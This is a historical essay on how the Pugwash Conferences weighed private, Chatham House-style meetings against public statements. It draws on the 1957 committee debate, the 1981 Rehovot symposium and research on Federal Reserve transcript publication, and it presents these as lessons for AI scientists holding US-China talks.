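# Closed discussion and public statements at the Pugwash conferences, and the same choice for AI scientists

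## How a Pugwash conference worked, and the choice made in 1957

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are international meetings at which scientists, later joined by officials and retired soldiers, discuss nuclear weapons and other threats to peace. They are named after a fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where 22 people from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957. The organisation that grew out of that meeting shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who ran it for its first sixteen years.

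The founders of Pugwash wanted scientists from hostile countries to talk freely, which is easier in private, but they also wanted to warn the world, which requires publicity. They were already arguing about how to combine these conflicting aims during the first meeting. AI scientists who hold talks despite the rivalry between the United States and China now face much the same choice.

### The Manifesto and the first meeting

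Pugwash began with a press conference, although its later discussions were private. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific went badly wrong and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces much of the worldwide alarm that followed to this accident. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, then 82, spoke about the danger on BBC radio that December, and about seven million people heard him, according to *Taking a Stand* (Nickerson, 2013). The physicist Max Born wrote to him afterwards and suggested that Nobel laureates sign a joint statement. Russell drafted one and sent it to Albert Einstein, who signed it shortly before his death in April 1955.

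Russell read the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to a packed hall in London on 9 July 1955, at a meeting chaired by Rotblat. Its eleven signatories warned governments and the public that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human race, and called on scientists to meet at a conference and look for ways to avert such a war.

Nickerson finds Russell's reasons for giving this job to scientists throughout his letters of the time. Russell thought that scientific training teaches detachment, that physicists bore some responsibility for the bomb, and that a text that eminent men of opposed politics could all sign would carry weight in a polarised debate. Many eminent men disagreed, or at least did not sign, including Niels Bohr, the British cancer researcher Alexander Haddow and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha. Yet Bhabha is on the list of participants that Pugwash (1958) drew up for its third conference,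 and Haddow is on the list for the Moscow conference of 1960. Two cases don't prove much, but evidently a scientist could refuse to join a public appeal and still see some point in a private meeting.

According to the University at Albany's guide to Eugene Rabinowitch's papers, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, 1957-1972*, Rotblat had been discussing such a meeting with Rabinowitch since 1954, before the Manifesto. Rabinowitch was a biophysicist in Illinois who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. By 1955 the two had an agenda covering the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, its international control, and the responsibility of scientists. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that the organisers first sent out invitations for New Delhi in December 1956. The Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising ended that plan, and they turned instead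 to Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio industrialist who had offered to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, his birthplace.

The Pugwash list of participants for 1957 includes fourteen physicists, a psychiatrist and a Harvard law professor, although histories usually describe the participants as 22 scientists. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union. Russell could not attend. Rotblat thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, and nobody expected a second one. It went well enough for the participants to issue a statement to the press and appoint a Continuing Committee of five to organise further conferences: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn from the Soviet Union.

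Russell's papers include a newspaper report from the village. According to the summary in BRACERS, the catalogue of his correspondence, the report opens with scientists from both camps debating "how much they should tell the world" about their conclusions.

### The rules of a conference

Pugwash had no written constitution. The Continuing Committee enforced its customary rules, mainly by controlling who was invited. It often invited people on the recommendation of someone already involved, and later the national groups, which began to form after 1958, also put forward names. Nobody could become a member. Kraft and Sachse (2020) explain in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* that a person who had attended one conference was a "Pugwashite" but had no claim to a second invitation.

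Participants came as individuals and spoke for no government, academy or other body. Rotblat cared about this rule most, but in a paper printed in the Pugwash newsletter (Pugwash, 1981), he granted that some participants arrived with a briefing and that some countries took care to send people with official views. Kraft and Sachse go further, saying that the state chose who went in the Soviet bloc and in China.

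Rotblat defended the rule by arguing that no one could admit to having instructions. A participant might argue fiercely for his government's position, but he could not reject a compromise by saying his instructions forbade it. He had to answer the argument or give way. If that is right, the rule could do some good even among people who were not independent, as long as they all pretended to be. The evidence is Rotblat's own experience of the meetings, which was longer than anyone else's, though he was hardly a disinterested observer.

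The working sessions were closed to the press and public, and followed what is now called the Chatham House Rule, after the London institute where it originated. Under the rule, those present may use what they hear, but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. According to Kraft and Sachse, the Continuing Committee put great weight on the ban on attribution. It was less strict about keeping attendance secret, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the names of participants in each of the first three conferences.

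A Pugwash conference looked much like an academic one and usually lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers beforehand and debated them in plenary session. From 1961 they also split into working groups, each of which discussed one subject and drafted a report on it. The organisers provided side rooms for private conversations between two or three people, and filled the evenings with banquets, concerts and walks for the same purpose. Kraft and Sachse regard this informality as carefully engineered.

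Most conferences ended with a short statement for the press. The proceedings had a narrower circulation. The committee sent them, along with a quarterly newsletter, to past participants, heads of state, and selected interested people and institutions. Kraft and colleagues count roughly 850 copies in all. Rotblat called these publications "semi-public".

The quietest route was for participants to go home and tell people in government what they had heard. Skobeltzyn and Alexander Topchiev, the leader of the Soviet group, belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and Rabinowitch, by contrast, were outsiders in London and Washington, where officials viewed Pugwash with suspicion, and they often had to rely on colleagues who were closer to power. Soviet leaders might therefore hear about a private conversation that went no further than a university in the West,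 at least until Western governments took more interest in the early 1960s.

Historians now class this kind of exchange as track-two dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between influential people from rival states who do not formally represent their governments. (Track one is ordinary diplomacy.) Participants have to be close enough to power for their views to matter, but independent enough to suggest an idea without committing anyone to it. Pugwash participants were not always that independent. Kraft and colleagues cite the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, who doubted in 1971 that Pugwash consistently counted as non-governmental, because communist countries sent official delegations.

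### Three types of meeting

Most of these habits took shape over several years. In the autumn of 1957 the committee had a name, a patron and no settled idea of what to do next. Rabinowitch and Rotblat therefore sketched three possible kinds of meeting, which Rotblat sets out as follows:

- Type A was a large meeting on general problems, which would pass resolutions addressed to the world.
- Type B was a smaller meeting, at which scientists would clarify their own thinking and study what scientific progress was doing to society.
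- Type C was smaller still. It would take up immediate political problems, and its main purpose was to influence national governments.

The three types differ in size, but more importantly in audience. Type A is for the public, type B for the scientists themselves and type C for governments. These correspond closely to the three objectives that, according to Kraft and colleagues, the founders had set out in July: to educate the public, to keep a channel open among scientists, and to influence governments. A group with all three objectives can still hold only one meeting at a time, and each type needs different people and a different way of talking.

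Rabinowitch and Rotblat sent a questionnaire to scientists in Britain and the United States, asking which type of conference they preferred. The great majority wanted type B or type C, in about equal numbers, and only a few wanted type A. Rotblat calls the answer quite clear, but he concedes that the sample was small and gives no figures. The poll can show that the Western scientists whom the organisers chose to ask had little interest in mass meetings and resolutions, but not what Soviet, Chinese or Japanese scientists wanted.

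### The debate of December 1957

The Continuing Committee met in London to settle the matter, with Russell in the chair. The minutes, listed among Russell's papers (BRACERS, 2014), are dated 18 to 20 December. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the University of Chicago, also attended, although he was not a member. In 1945 he had petitioned the American government not to use the atomic bomb on Japanese cities.

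Rotblat twice described what followed, and his accounts differ on who led the debate. In "Should Pugwash go Public?", his other 1981 paper for the Pugwash newsletter, Russell led the argument for open meetings and Szilard the argument for closed ones, and Szilard won. In the 2001 article, Szilard argues for type C and Rabinowitch for type B. Russell chairs, and the article gives no opinion of his. After two days of heated debate, the committee decides to pursue both types, though not at the same time, and to call large public meetings only rarely.

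The most likely explanation is that the committee faced two questions and Rotblat recalled a different one each time. The first was whether Pugwash should address the world from open meetings, which is roughly type A. Russell and Szilard took opposite sides, and Russell lost, as the questionnaire had suggested he would. The second was whether closed meetings, once the committee had chosen them, were for working out what scientists thought or for influencing governments. Szilard and Rabinowitch disagreed on this, and neither won outright. If so, the accounts agree on the result. They also agree on Szilard's position, since someone who wanted small meetings to influence governments would naturally want them closed.

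Within two weeks of the first conference, Szilard (1957) complained in writing that the meeting had spent most of its effort on preparing a public statement and would have been more useful without it. He had refused to sign the statement because he found its passage on bomb tests misleading. He proposed a series of meetings, each lasting ten days to two weeks, with perhaps twenty scientists and a number of observers whose opinions carried weight. The scientists would think aloud while the observers, some of them too close to government to speak freely, listened. The observers would then pass on their own clarified thoughts to officials or the educated public. He suggested that even Khrushchev and Nixon might be invited in time.

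He did not want secrecy. He accepted that a communiqué was unavoidable, but thought the participants should agree before they met on what kind of text it would be. It could list the topics and mention views that people had put forward, without attempting a consensus. Nobody would then need to spend the last days of a conference fighting over wording.

Rabinowitch's outlook was different. After the first conference he wrote to Russell that he wanted further meetings on the immediate future and also "long-range educational activity" (quoted in BRACERS) to change how nations and their leaders regarded one another. This is mainly an argument for type B, with a little of type A.

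Russell's position is harder to determine. He was certainly used to campaigning in public. The *New Statesman* had printed his open letter to Khrushchev and Eisenhower on 23 November, less than four weeks before the committee met, and that same month he told Eaton he hoped that a larger conference, which Soviet scientists had suggested, would become possible. But he had also found some of Szilard's memorandum sensible, and had told Eaton he would accept the opinion of the first meeting's organisers on what the scientists should do next. He therefore seems unlikely to have been ready to fight for two days. Perhaps he argued for openness and gave way early, which would explain why he is missing from the later account.

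The 1981 version especially calls for some caution. Rotblat wrote it for a symposium on the future of Pugwash, where he was arguing against opening the meetings, and his case was helped by saying that the founders had already debated the question and chosen to keep them closed. He added that Russell later came to agree, having concluded that groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British mass movement, were better placed to address the public. Neither account reports what Skobeltzyn thought, though he was the only committee member from the communist side.

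The committee held two very different conferences in 1958. The first, at Lac Beauport in Quebec that spring, brought together 22 participants for twelve days to discuss the dangers of the present situation and ways of reducing them. It closely resembled the meeting described in Szilard's memorandum. Three of the newcomers, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Colonel Richard Leghorn, had been on the mailing list for that memorandum, and a fourth, the political scientist Morton Grodzins, had worked with Szilard to plan Szilard's own series of meetings. The other conference, in September, brought about seventy people to Kitzbühel in Austria for a broader discussion of the atomic age. Participants then went on to Vienna, where ten of the scientists spoke to nearly 10,000 people and the conference issued its Vienna Declaration.

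Within nine months of the London meeting, Pugwash had tried all three types. Type B became the annual conference, and type C became the small workshops, which eventually numbered up to ten a year. Large public meetings remained an exception. The Pugwash Continuing Committee still considered the question open. In a further questionnaire, it asked scientists whether they would prefer study groups on specific problems, national groups with a coordinating centre, or an international organisation to promote the aims of the Vienna Declaration.

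### Honest broker and issue advocate

The founders had no settled terms for the roles they were choosing between, but the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. later provided useful ones in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate is an expert or body that tries to narrow the choice by arguing for a particular policy. An honest broker clarifies or widens the options open to decision-makers without pressing for one of them. In the 1950s debate over bomb tests, an advocate would have campaigned for a complete ban. A broker would have laid out the options of a complete ban, a ban on atmospheric tests alone, a limit on the size of explosions and no agreement, with the risks of each and the means of checking compliance. Both roles are respectable for a scientist.

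It is difficult for one body to do both, partly because of how others will read its work. A government that dislikes a test ban has reason to distrust a list of options from people who have just demanded one. Even if the list is fair, the government may wonder what they left out. The risk is greater for a group with members from two hostile blocs, because almost any position it takes on disarmament will resemble one side's official line.

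A broker also needs the people in the room to disagree, since the range of options comes from their disagreement, whereas an advocate needs them to agree on a position. Rotblat wrote in the Pugwash newsletter that a mass campaign implies an agreed policy, which Pugwash could not and should not have, because it "basically is a debating society". Szilard had a similar but more practical objection to the first conference, which was that work on a common text took hours away from discussion.

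A closed meeting, though, can serve advocacy as well as honest brokering. Type B, where scientists sort out their own ideas, comes nearest to brokering, and type A is plainly advocacy. Type C, a small private meeting that aims to influence governments, could be either, since it may give officials a better view of their choices or press one policy on them where no critic can hear. The 1957 decision settled who would attend but not what they should try to do there.

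The organisation could stay neutral while its members campaigned in their own names, as Rotblat broadly recommended. Even he found it hard to keep the two roles separate. In the same paper of 1981 he proposed that Pugwash prepare factual material for the mass movements against the arms race "and thus facilitate their aims". An honest broker should supply correct information about the effects of a nuclear war, but a body that does so to help one side of a political dispute has begun to take that side.

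## The case for keeping the meetings closed

At the 1981 symposium where Rotblat argued against opening the meetings, Francesco Calogero made the fullest case for keeping a low profile. Calogero was a theoretical physicist at the University of Rome who later became secretary-general of Pugwash. Thirty people had gathered at Rehovot in Israel to discuss the organisation's future. Arms control was going badly, with Soviet troops in Afghanistan and talks on strategic weapons stalled, and some participants thought that Pugwash should go to the public. Calogero argued in a paper, which the Pugwash newsletter printed as "The Future of Pugwash", that the organisation's future should be essentially the same as its past.

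Calogero had lost patience with the demand to "go public" because he thought it would achieve so little. A statement might earn "a few headlines in a few newspapers", an effect he called "ridiculously tiny" beside that of discreet contacts between eminent people. Working through Pugwash multiplied a scientist's influence many times over, he wrote, but that influence still remained "marginal, perhaps negligible". He argued only that scientists had more influence in private than in public, and that pursuing publicity could destroy their private influence.

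### Why Pugwash should not have a line

Pugwash had few formal rules, so Calogero regarded the trust between its participants as its main asset. That trust rested on gentlemen's agreements, which he doubted could survive "the heat of propaganda pressures". He expected public positions to erode these agreements, for two reasons.

One argument for closed meetings is that they are more likely to attract hawks, people who put military strength ahead of disarmament. Calogero wanted hawks to attend, especially those with access to decision-makers. If only supporters of disarmament have examined a plan to limit missiles, it has not been tested against the objections that generals and defence ministers will raise. A hawk who is persuaded by the plan can also vouch for it to people who would ignore a peace campaigner. But a hawk would probably stay away from an advocacy group's meetings, because attending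 would seem to endorse its cause, he would have to explain himself at home, and he could expect the conclusions to be already written.

A workshop on nuclear forces in Europe, which Pugwash had held in Geneva a few days earlier, shows both the appeal of this argument and its limits. The 24 participants, Calogero among them, included a serving Norwegian lieutenant general, an official of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, Poland's deputy foreign minister and E. P. Thompson, the English historian and campaigner against nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine the general sharing a platform with Thompson at a rally. Closed meetings may be necessary to attract hawks, but closing this one evidently wasn't enough to bring in anyone from the Reagan administration, arguably the government that supporters of arms control most needed to win over.

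Uzi Smilansky, an Israeli participant who seconded Calogero's paper, had a similar worry. Without links to people in government, he wrote, Pugwash would be "just another debating club", and he suspected that its standing with outsiders was falling. His evidence was that Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Cyrus Vance and other former officials had stayed away from Rehovot because of other commitments. This is weak evidence, because busy people might well skip a symposium on an organisation's internal affairs but still attend a workshop on missiles.

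Pugwash was arguably already an advocacy group. The historian Kraft (2018) places it among the "transnational advocacy networks" of the Cold War, which combined scientific exchange with the promotion of arms control and disarmament. Calogero's answer to such doubts was that everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe and people differ only over the means. This argument holds for preventing nuclear war but is weaker for disarmament, which is one of the disputed means, since a convinced hawk thinks that strong forces prevent war better than weak ones. Pugwash could debate a particular treaty without taking a position on it, but its general leaning would have been obvious to any hawk.

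Calogero's other reason was that some participants could safely say less than others. In some countries, he wrote, an eminent person could criticise his own government in public, even abroad, and still influence its policy. In others this was "quite impossible". Because Pugwash worked by consensus, a joint text could in effect contain only what the least free participants could safely endorse.

Issuing public statements exposed Pugwash to what Calogero called a constant risk of appearing biased "by omission if not by commission". Suppose everyone at a meeting privately believes that the United States and the Soviet Union have each deployed a dangerous missile. The American participants can sign a sentence criticising the American missile, but the Soviet participants cannot sign one criticising theirs, so the drafters remove the sentence about the Soviet missile. The statement then criticises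 only the United States, although nobody at the meeting holds such a one-sided view.

Two other papers from the symposium illustrate the difference. Etienne Bauer of Paris asked whether the Brezhnev doctrine, under which a socialist country had to remain socialist, was a form of imperialism, and asked the same about the American Monroe doctrine. Vassili Emelyanov of Moscow quoted Brezhnev's assurance that Soviet thoughts were "pure and noble", and criticised nothing his own government had done. Emelyanov may have believed every word, but a reader couldn't tell whether he did, and would have had the same difficulty with any joint text that needed his agreement.

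Calogero admitted that restraint is hard to defend when everyone present agrees, because the group naturally wants to announce its view. He thought the damage would come from making such announcements "time and again". The symposium largely took his side, agreeing that Pugwash should re-emphasise the privacy of its discussions and normally keep a low profile.

Calogero also expected the accumulated trust to matter most in a crisis, when other channels close. Rotblat gave the example of an American-Soviet arms control committee that had grown out of Pugwash but whose participants were closer to their governments. It broke up when the Vietnam War became serious, while the Pugwash talks continued. Later, when the Federation of American Scientists called for a boycott of Soviet scientists over the treatment of dissidents, it exempted Pugwash. Both cases favour unofficial talks, but they are weaker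 evidence for closed ones, because Rotblat attributed the committee's breakup to its semi-official character and not to publicity.

### How privacy changes what people say

Calogero was mainly arguing against joint statements. A group could accept everything he wrote, issue no statements, and still let reporters sit in on its sessions. Rotblat treated whether to admit reporters as a separate question. He was sure that an audience would "inhibit a free debate and encourage speech making", and he expected reporters to pick up any sensational or half-baked idea and attribute it to someone by name.

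Pugwash tried a compromise at several conferences, where it admitted selected science writers as observers under its usual rules on reporting. It gave this up because press coverage barely increased and because some of the writers "talked a great deal, to the annoyance of participants". Unfortunately, Rotblat doesn't record whether their presence made the scientists more guarded.

Unfinished ideas gain the most from discussion, and an audience is likely to discourage people from discussing them openly. In a closed session, a participant can propose an idea he hasn't thought through, hear an objection and drop it, and only the people in the room will know he was wrong. In front of reporters, the idea is taken as his position. Dropping it looks like weakness or confusion, so he may defend it after he has stopped believing it, or not raise it until he is certain.

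Publicly suggesting that one's own country might make a concession is riskier still. Until the other side responds, a participant's opponents at home can accuse him of offering something for nothing, and the other government may treat his suggestion as the new starting point for bargaining. If he makes the suggestion in a closed meeting, he can say afterwards that he was only thinking aloud.

Public meetings also reward scientists for speeches that persuade nobody on the other side. A scientist who denounces the other side's missiles, for example, may gain credit at home. In a closed meeting, he gains nothing from such a speech, so he may as well try to persuade the other participants.

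An invented example shows how much the lower risk can matter. Suppose a scientist is deciding whether to suggest that his country accept more inspections of its test sites. He values the result at 3 if the other side matches the concession. If it doesn't, he loses 5 if he made the suggestion in public but only 1 if he made it in private. Let *p* be the chance of a match.

- In public he can expect 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than 5/8, or 62.5 percent.
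- In private he can expect 3*p* − 1(1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* is greater than 1/4, or 25 percent.

At even odds, the public offer is worth −1 to him and the private offer +1. If the chance is anywhere between a quarter and five-eighths, he should make the offer only in private. If people on both sides reason this way, a public meeting may end with no offers even though both sides would have welcomed the exchange.

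But the harm he expects from speaking in private depends on whom he trusts in the room. A Soviet scientist who expected a colleague to report on him might put it at 4 instead of 1. His threshold would then rise to 4/7, or about 57 percent, which is nearly as high as in public. Closing the meetings may therefore have done the least for the people who most needed protection. A private concession is also less convincing, because the other side knows that the speaker has staked less of his reputation on it than he would in public. It may be only a feeler or a bluff.

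### Bargaining with the doors open or shut

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster identified another drawback of privacy when he compared the closed convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787 with the open French assembly of 1789. People who speak in public feel obliged to defend even selfish demands by appealing to the common good, and this pretence comes to constrain them. Elster calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy. In private they can drop the pretence and trade threats and favours.

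Pugwash seems to have avoided this problem. Under the rule that Rotblat defended, even a participant with instructions from his government had to keep up the pretence of speaking for himself in closed sessions, and the others could hold him to it. This is probably the best argument for Pugwash's kind of closed meeting, since ordinary closed negotiations between official delegations have no such rule.

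James Madison, who took part in the 1787 convention, thought secrecy had been critical to its success. He believed full publicity would have made members more reluctant to express their true opinions. Meade and Stasavage, who cite his view, are among the economists and political scientists who have since built formal models of this idea. The models usually start with a negotiator who cares how people at home see him.

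John Fingleton and Michael Raith build such a model in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, whose title reverses Woodrow Wilson's 1918 demand for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Two agents bargain on behalf of their principals, much as diplomats do for their governments. Some agents are better than others at judging what the opponent wants, but the principals don't know how skilled their own agents are. A principal sees only the final outcome when the bargaining is closed, but every move when it is open. In open bargaining, a less skilled agent bargains more aggressively than he would in private, hoping to pass for a skilled one.

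Stasavage examines the same problem in international organisations in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). He grants that openness makes officials easier to hold to account, and uses a game-theoretic model to weigh this gain against the possible harm to bargaining.

These models fit Pugwash only loosely, because its participants exchanged ideas and could not sign treaties. But they still had to consider how people at home would react. For a Soviet scientist, the equivalent of the principal was the state, which decided whether he could travel to the next conference.

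### The Federal Reserve's accidental experiment

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of open and closed meetings comes from central banking, because no Pugwash conference has been run both ways. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, consists of seven Washington governors and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All 19 members join in the discussion, though only twelve vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, but members believed that no verbatim record survived.

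Under pressure from Congress, the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed in October 1993 that typed transcripts of the tapes were still in the archives. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they expected publication. Greenspan had predicted the result when he told Congress that members would no longer risk "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" and that the record would become bland and sterile.

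Meade and Stasavage tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and then the committee voted. After 1993 members were less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal, even when the analysis allowed for economic conditions and forecasts. Their votes had always been public, so the transcripts should not have affected them, and Meade and Stasavage found that they did not. Members also became less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud and then vote for his proposal, as one would expect if their spoken words had become almost as public as their votes.

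FOMC members had been franker in discussion than in their votes. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the two for 1989 to 1997. By her corrected figures (the original ones were much higher), voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8 percent of the time and nonvoting members 19.3 percent, while 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents. Meade suggests that members may have kept small disagreements out of the vote because they thought frequent dissents would weaken the institution.

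So far, the evidence supports Greenspan and, by extension, Calogero. It becomes more complicated with Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, who used software to analyse the words and topics of each member's contributions. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from the later discussion of policy, where they have to react to the chairman's proposal. In the policy discussion after 1993, the average member

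- made 15.7 percent fewer statements,
- asked 29.4 percent fewer questions,
- spoke 29.9 percent more words, and
- cited 44.6 percent more numbers.

Members had evidently begun to read out prepared remarks. But some of the change could have other causes. The economy was different, and the staff had started to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed short interjections.

Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers, who still had reputations to make, with members with about twenty more years at the Federal Reserve. In the policy discussion, newcomers cut back their questions and statements more than the veterans did and became relatively less likely to dissent. But in the discussion of the economy, they cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a false starting date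 of October 1990, they found no such pattern.

Publicity thus made inexperienced members both more timid and better prepared. To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics a member raised in the first discussion reappeared in what others said in the second. Inexperienced members gained influence by this measure, especially over Greenspan, and the researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as important as the loss of candour. That seems reasonable, but a member can influence what his colleagues discuss without improving their decisions.

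Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, study the decisions themselves, using 5,570 individual recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They confirm that disagreement fell. In their simplest before-and-after comparison, the average governor's rate of disagreement with the chairman dropped by about ten percentage points, from 29 percent, and the average regional president's by about four. But they also estimated, using a model, that members recommended the right policy for the state of the economy more often under transparency overall, and especially in recessions, although secrecy did better in booms. Members who expected publication held back their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates because they wanted to appear competent and impartial.

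This result is the strongest evidence against closed meetings, since it suggests that a committee can give better advice even when its members become less candid. It depends on a model that reduces each choice to tighter or looser policy, but there is no obvious reason why that simplification should favour openness.

Whether publicity would have improved discussion at Pugwash depends largely on what the audience rewards. A central banker who wants to impress financial experts has to look competent and unbiased, so publicity encourages good judgement, but a Soviet physicist in 1960 had to look loyal. The study by Iaryczower and colleagues offers a little evidence about what happens when members answer to separate audiences. Regional bank presidents serve particular districts, and after 1993 they responded more strongly to local unemployment when they recommended a rate. In the study's simulations,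 larger differences between regions led to more policy errors under transparency but had no effect under secrecy. If publicity can make colleagues in the same institution favour their home districts, it would presumably put much more pressure on scientists from hostile states to favour their own countries.

Candid talk may also move elsewhere. Governors dissented 208 times in official votes between 1957 and 2013, but Calomiris (2020) points out that they almost stopped from 1994 onwards. Regional presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents from 1994 to 2013. He infers that members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such talks explain their own results, which became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents, most of whom work far from Washington. But they quote a former governor, Laurence Meyer, who remembered Greenspan calling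 on each governor during the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Pugwash participants already had side rooms and evening walks, and would probably have used them more if reporters had been in the plenary sessions.

These findings all concern a committee that still met in private and published its members' words after five years. That is closer to lifting the Chatham House Rule after a delay than to admitting the press. If a delayed record changed how officials in secure, senior posts spoke, live reporting would probably have changed it more.

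### Elitist, unaccountable and easily used

Martin Kaplan, then director-general of Pugwash, told the symposium that critics usually called the organization elitist because it met in private, restricted who could take part, and tried to influence events from the inside instead of through public pressure.

Calogero argued that good scientists are an elite and told his colleagues not to be ashamed of it. The purpose of Pugwash, he said, was to use some of their qualities for everyone else's benefit. Scientists share interests and an ethos across borders, so they can keep talking when their governments are enemies, and they understand new technology better than most people. He was less sure of the popular idea that they are more reasonable than other people, though he thought they might be more reasonable than those who ran world affairs. He also counted their amateurism as an advantage, because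 the meetings needed people innocent enough to look at a problem afresh as well as military experts and officials.

By his own standard, though, Pugwash was becoming less elite. Patricia Lindop, a British participant, reported that Nobel laureates had made up 12.5 percent of those at the annual conferences in the first five years and only about 2 percent in the most recent period. Over the same time, the share of physical scientists among newcomers had fallen from 60 to 30 percent, while that of social scientists had risen from 18 to 53 percent. Shalheveth Freier of the Weizmann Institute, which hosted the symposium, wanted to reverse the trend with a smaller membership and "selectivity rather than democratization". Neither showed that the newer participants were worse at talking across the divide, the quality Calogero prized most.

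Samuel Okoye of the University of Nigeria raised a deeper objection, about whose dangers counted. He wrote that only the "privileged, overfed, and luxuried members of the world society" feared a nuclear Armageddon, and that for people living in misery a nuclear war would be one more disaster among many. The symposium's report replied that a nuclear war would be terrible for all countries and that many other organisations already worked on development. This reply justifies the choice of subject fairly well, but it does not answer the complaint that a self-selected group had made the choice. Closed meetings also made it harder for outsiders to object.

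Research on bargaining gives that complaint some support. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman report an experiment in which subjects who had to compete for favours from those in power did so privately. When all communication had to be public, they competed less and the outcomes became more equal. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, acknowledges evidence that states settle more readily in private, but argues that privacy also lets them strike deals at other countries' expense.

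A defender of Pugwash can reply that its participants had nothing to divide among themselves. They could not bind their governments, and any idea they took home had to survive official scrutiny, and in a democracy public scrutiny too, before it became policy. Pugwash also did not conceal that it was meeting. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, mentions a conference that stressed that the meetings were "private, but not secret". But an outsider who knows that a meeting took place still can't find out which arguments a minister's adviser heard there. Publishing a full record some years later would help, though the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that even with a five-year delay, participants would be somewhat less candid.

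The objection that governments could easily use such meetings is harder to dismiss. Bauer thought small, secret meetings were more effective than ever, but conceded that the rule about speaking as individuals was "not equally true for all the members". A government that selected its participants could use them to float a proposal it might later disown, to collect information, or to mislead others about its intentions. Staff of the US Senate also objected to the secrecy. In Malis and Smith's (2021) model of diplomacy between leaders, closed meetings allow private exchanges of favours that always benefit the foreign power.

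Calogero's best answer would be that publicity offers a propagandist more than a closed session does. A slanted sentence in a communiqué can reach newspapers around the world under the names of eminent scientists. A propagandist who makes the same claim in a closed session has to defend it against specialists from the other side, who can question him for several days. Outsiders, however, have to trust that the specialists questioned him.

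## The case for speaking to the public

Bertrand Russell's reading of the Manifesto in July 1955 brought more than the few headlines Calogero expected from a public statement. Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalls that hundreds of letters and cables of support came in. One of them, written four days after the reading, was Cyrus Eaton's offer to pay for a conference, so the closed meetings got their first host through a public appeal.

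In the same lecture, Rotblat gives a third account of the London meeting of December 1957. In this one, Russell clearly favoured type A, the large public meeting, while Szilard was "vehemently for type C". The committee had to vote, which Rotblat says it never did again, and a narrow majority chose small private meetings as the main activity. Rotblat was speaking forty years later, but if he remembered the vote correctly, the committee was much more evenly divided than the scientists who had answered the questionnaire, few of whom wanted type A.

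### William Epstein's argument

At the Rehovot symposium of 1981, where Calogero defended the low profile, William Epstein wanted to abandon it. Epstein was a disarmament adviser from New York. His paper takes up barely a page of the Pugwash newsletter, and its reasoning runs as follows:

- In twenty years governments had concluded eight multilateral treaties and about a dozen American-Soviet agreements, yet the arms race was getting worse. Efforts to curb it had therefore failed, and Pugwash had failed too.
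- Nobody could blame a shortage of ideas. Proposals existed "in abundance", and a special session of the United Nations had adopted the most important ones by consensus in 1978.
- Governments lacked the political will to carry them out.
- Only the pressure of public opinion could create that will.
- Pugwash should therefore "go public" and spread information about its work as widely as possible.

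Epstein starts with a harsh standard, counting Pugwash as a failure unless the arms race stops, although the race might have been worse without it. Klaus Gottstein, a physicist from Munich, reminded the same symposium that the world had avoided nuclear war and thought Pugwash might have helped, but neither man could show what would have happened without Pugwash.

Epstein's argument about ideas is stronger. In April 1981 Pugwash held a workshop in Geneva on chemical weapons. Two participants, Julian Perry Robinson and Karlheinz Lohs, reported that few purely technical questions still needed an answer before governments could agree on a treaty, and that the official negotiators were waiting for the Reagan administration to make up its mind. This is the situation Epstein describes. But the workshop also ran into the unsolved problem of how a country that truthfully declares its few old chemical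 weapons could convince enemies who wrongly believe it has a large modern arsenal. Political will doesn't solve that problem, and a text that every government can accept has probably avoided such questions.

Saying that governments lacked the "political will" to disarm also explains little, because it comes close to saying only that they failed to disarm. Gottstein attributed the failure mainly to fear, with roots in history, ideology and economics. If he was right, demands for disarmament would do little good unless they also made people less afraid. He warned that constantly repeating unwelcome facts leads to resignation unless someone offers a realistic way out.

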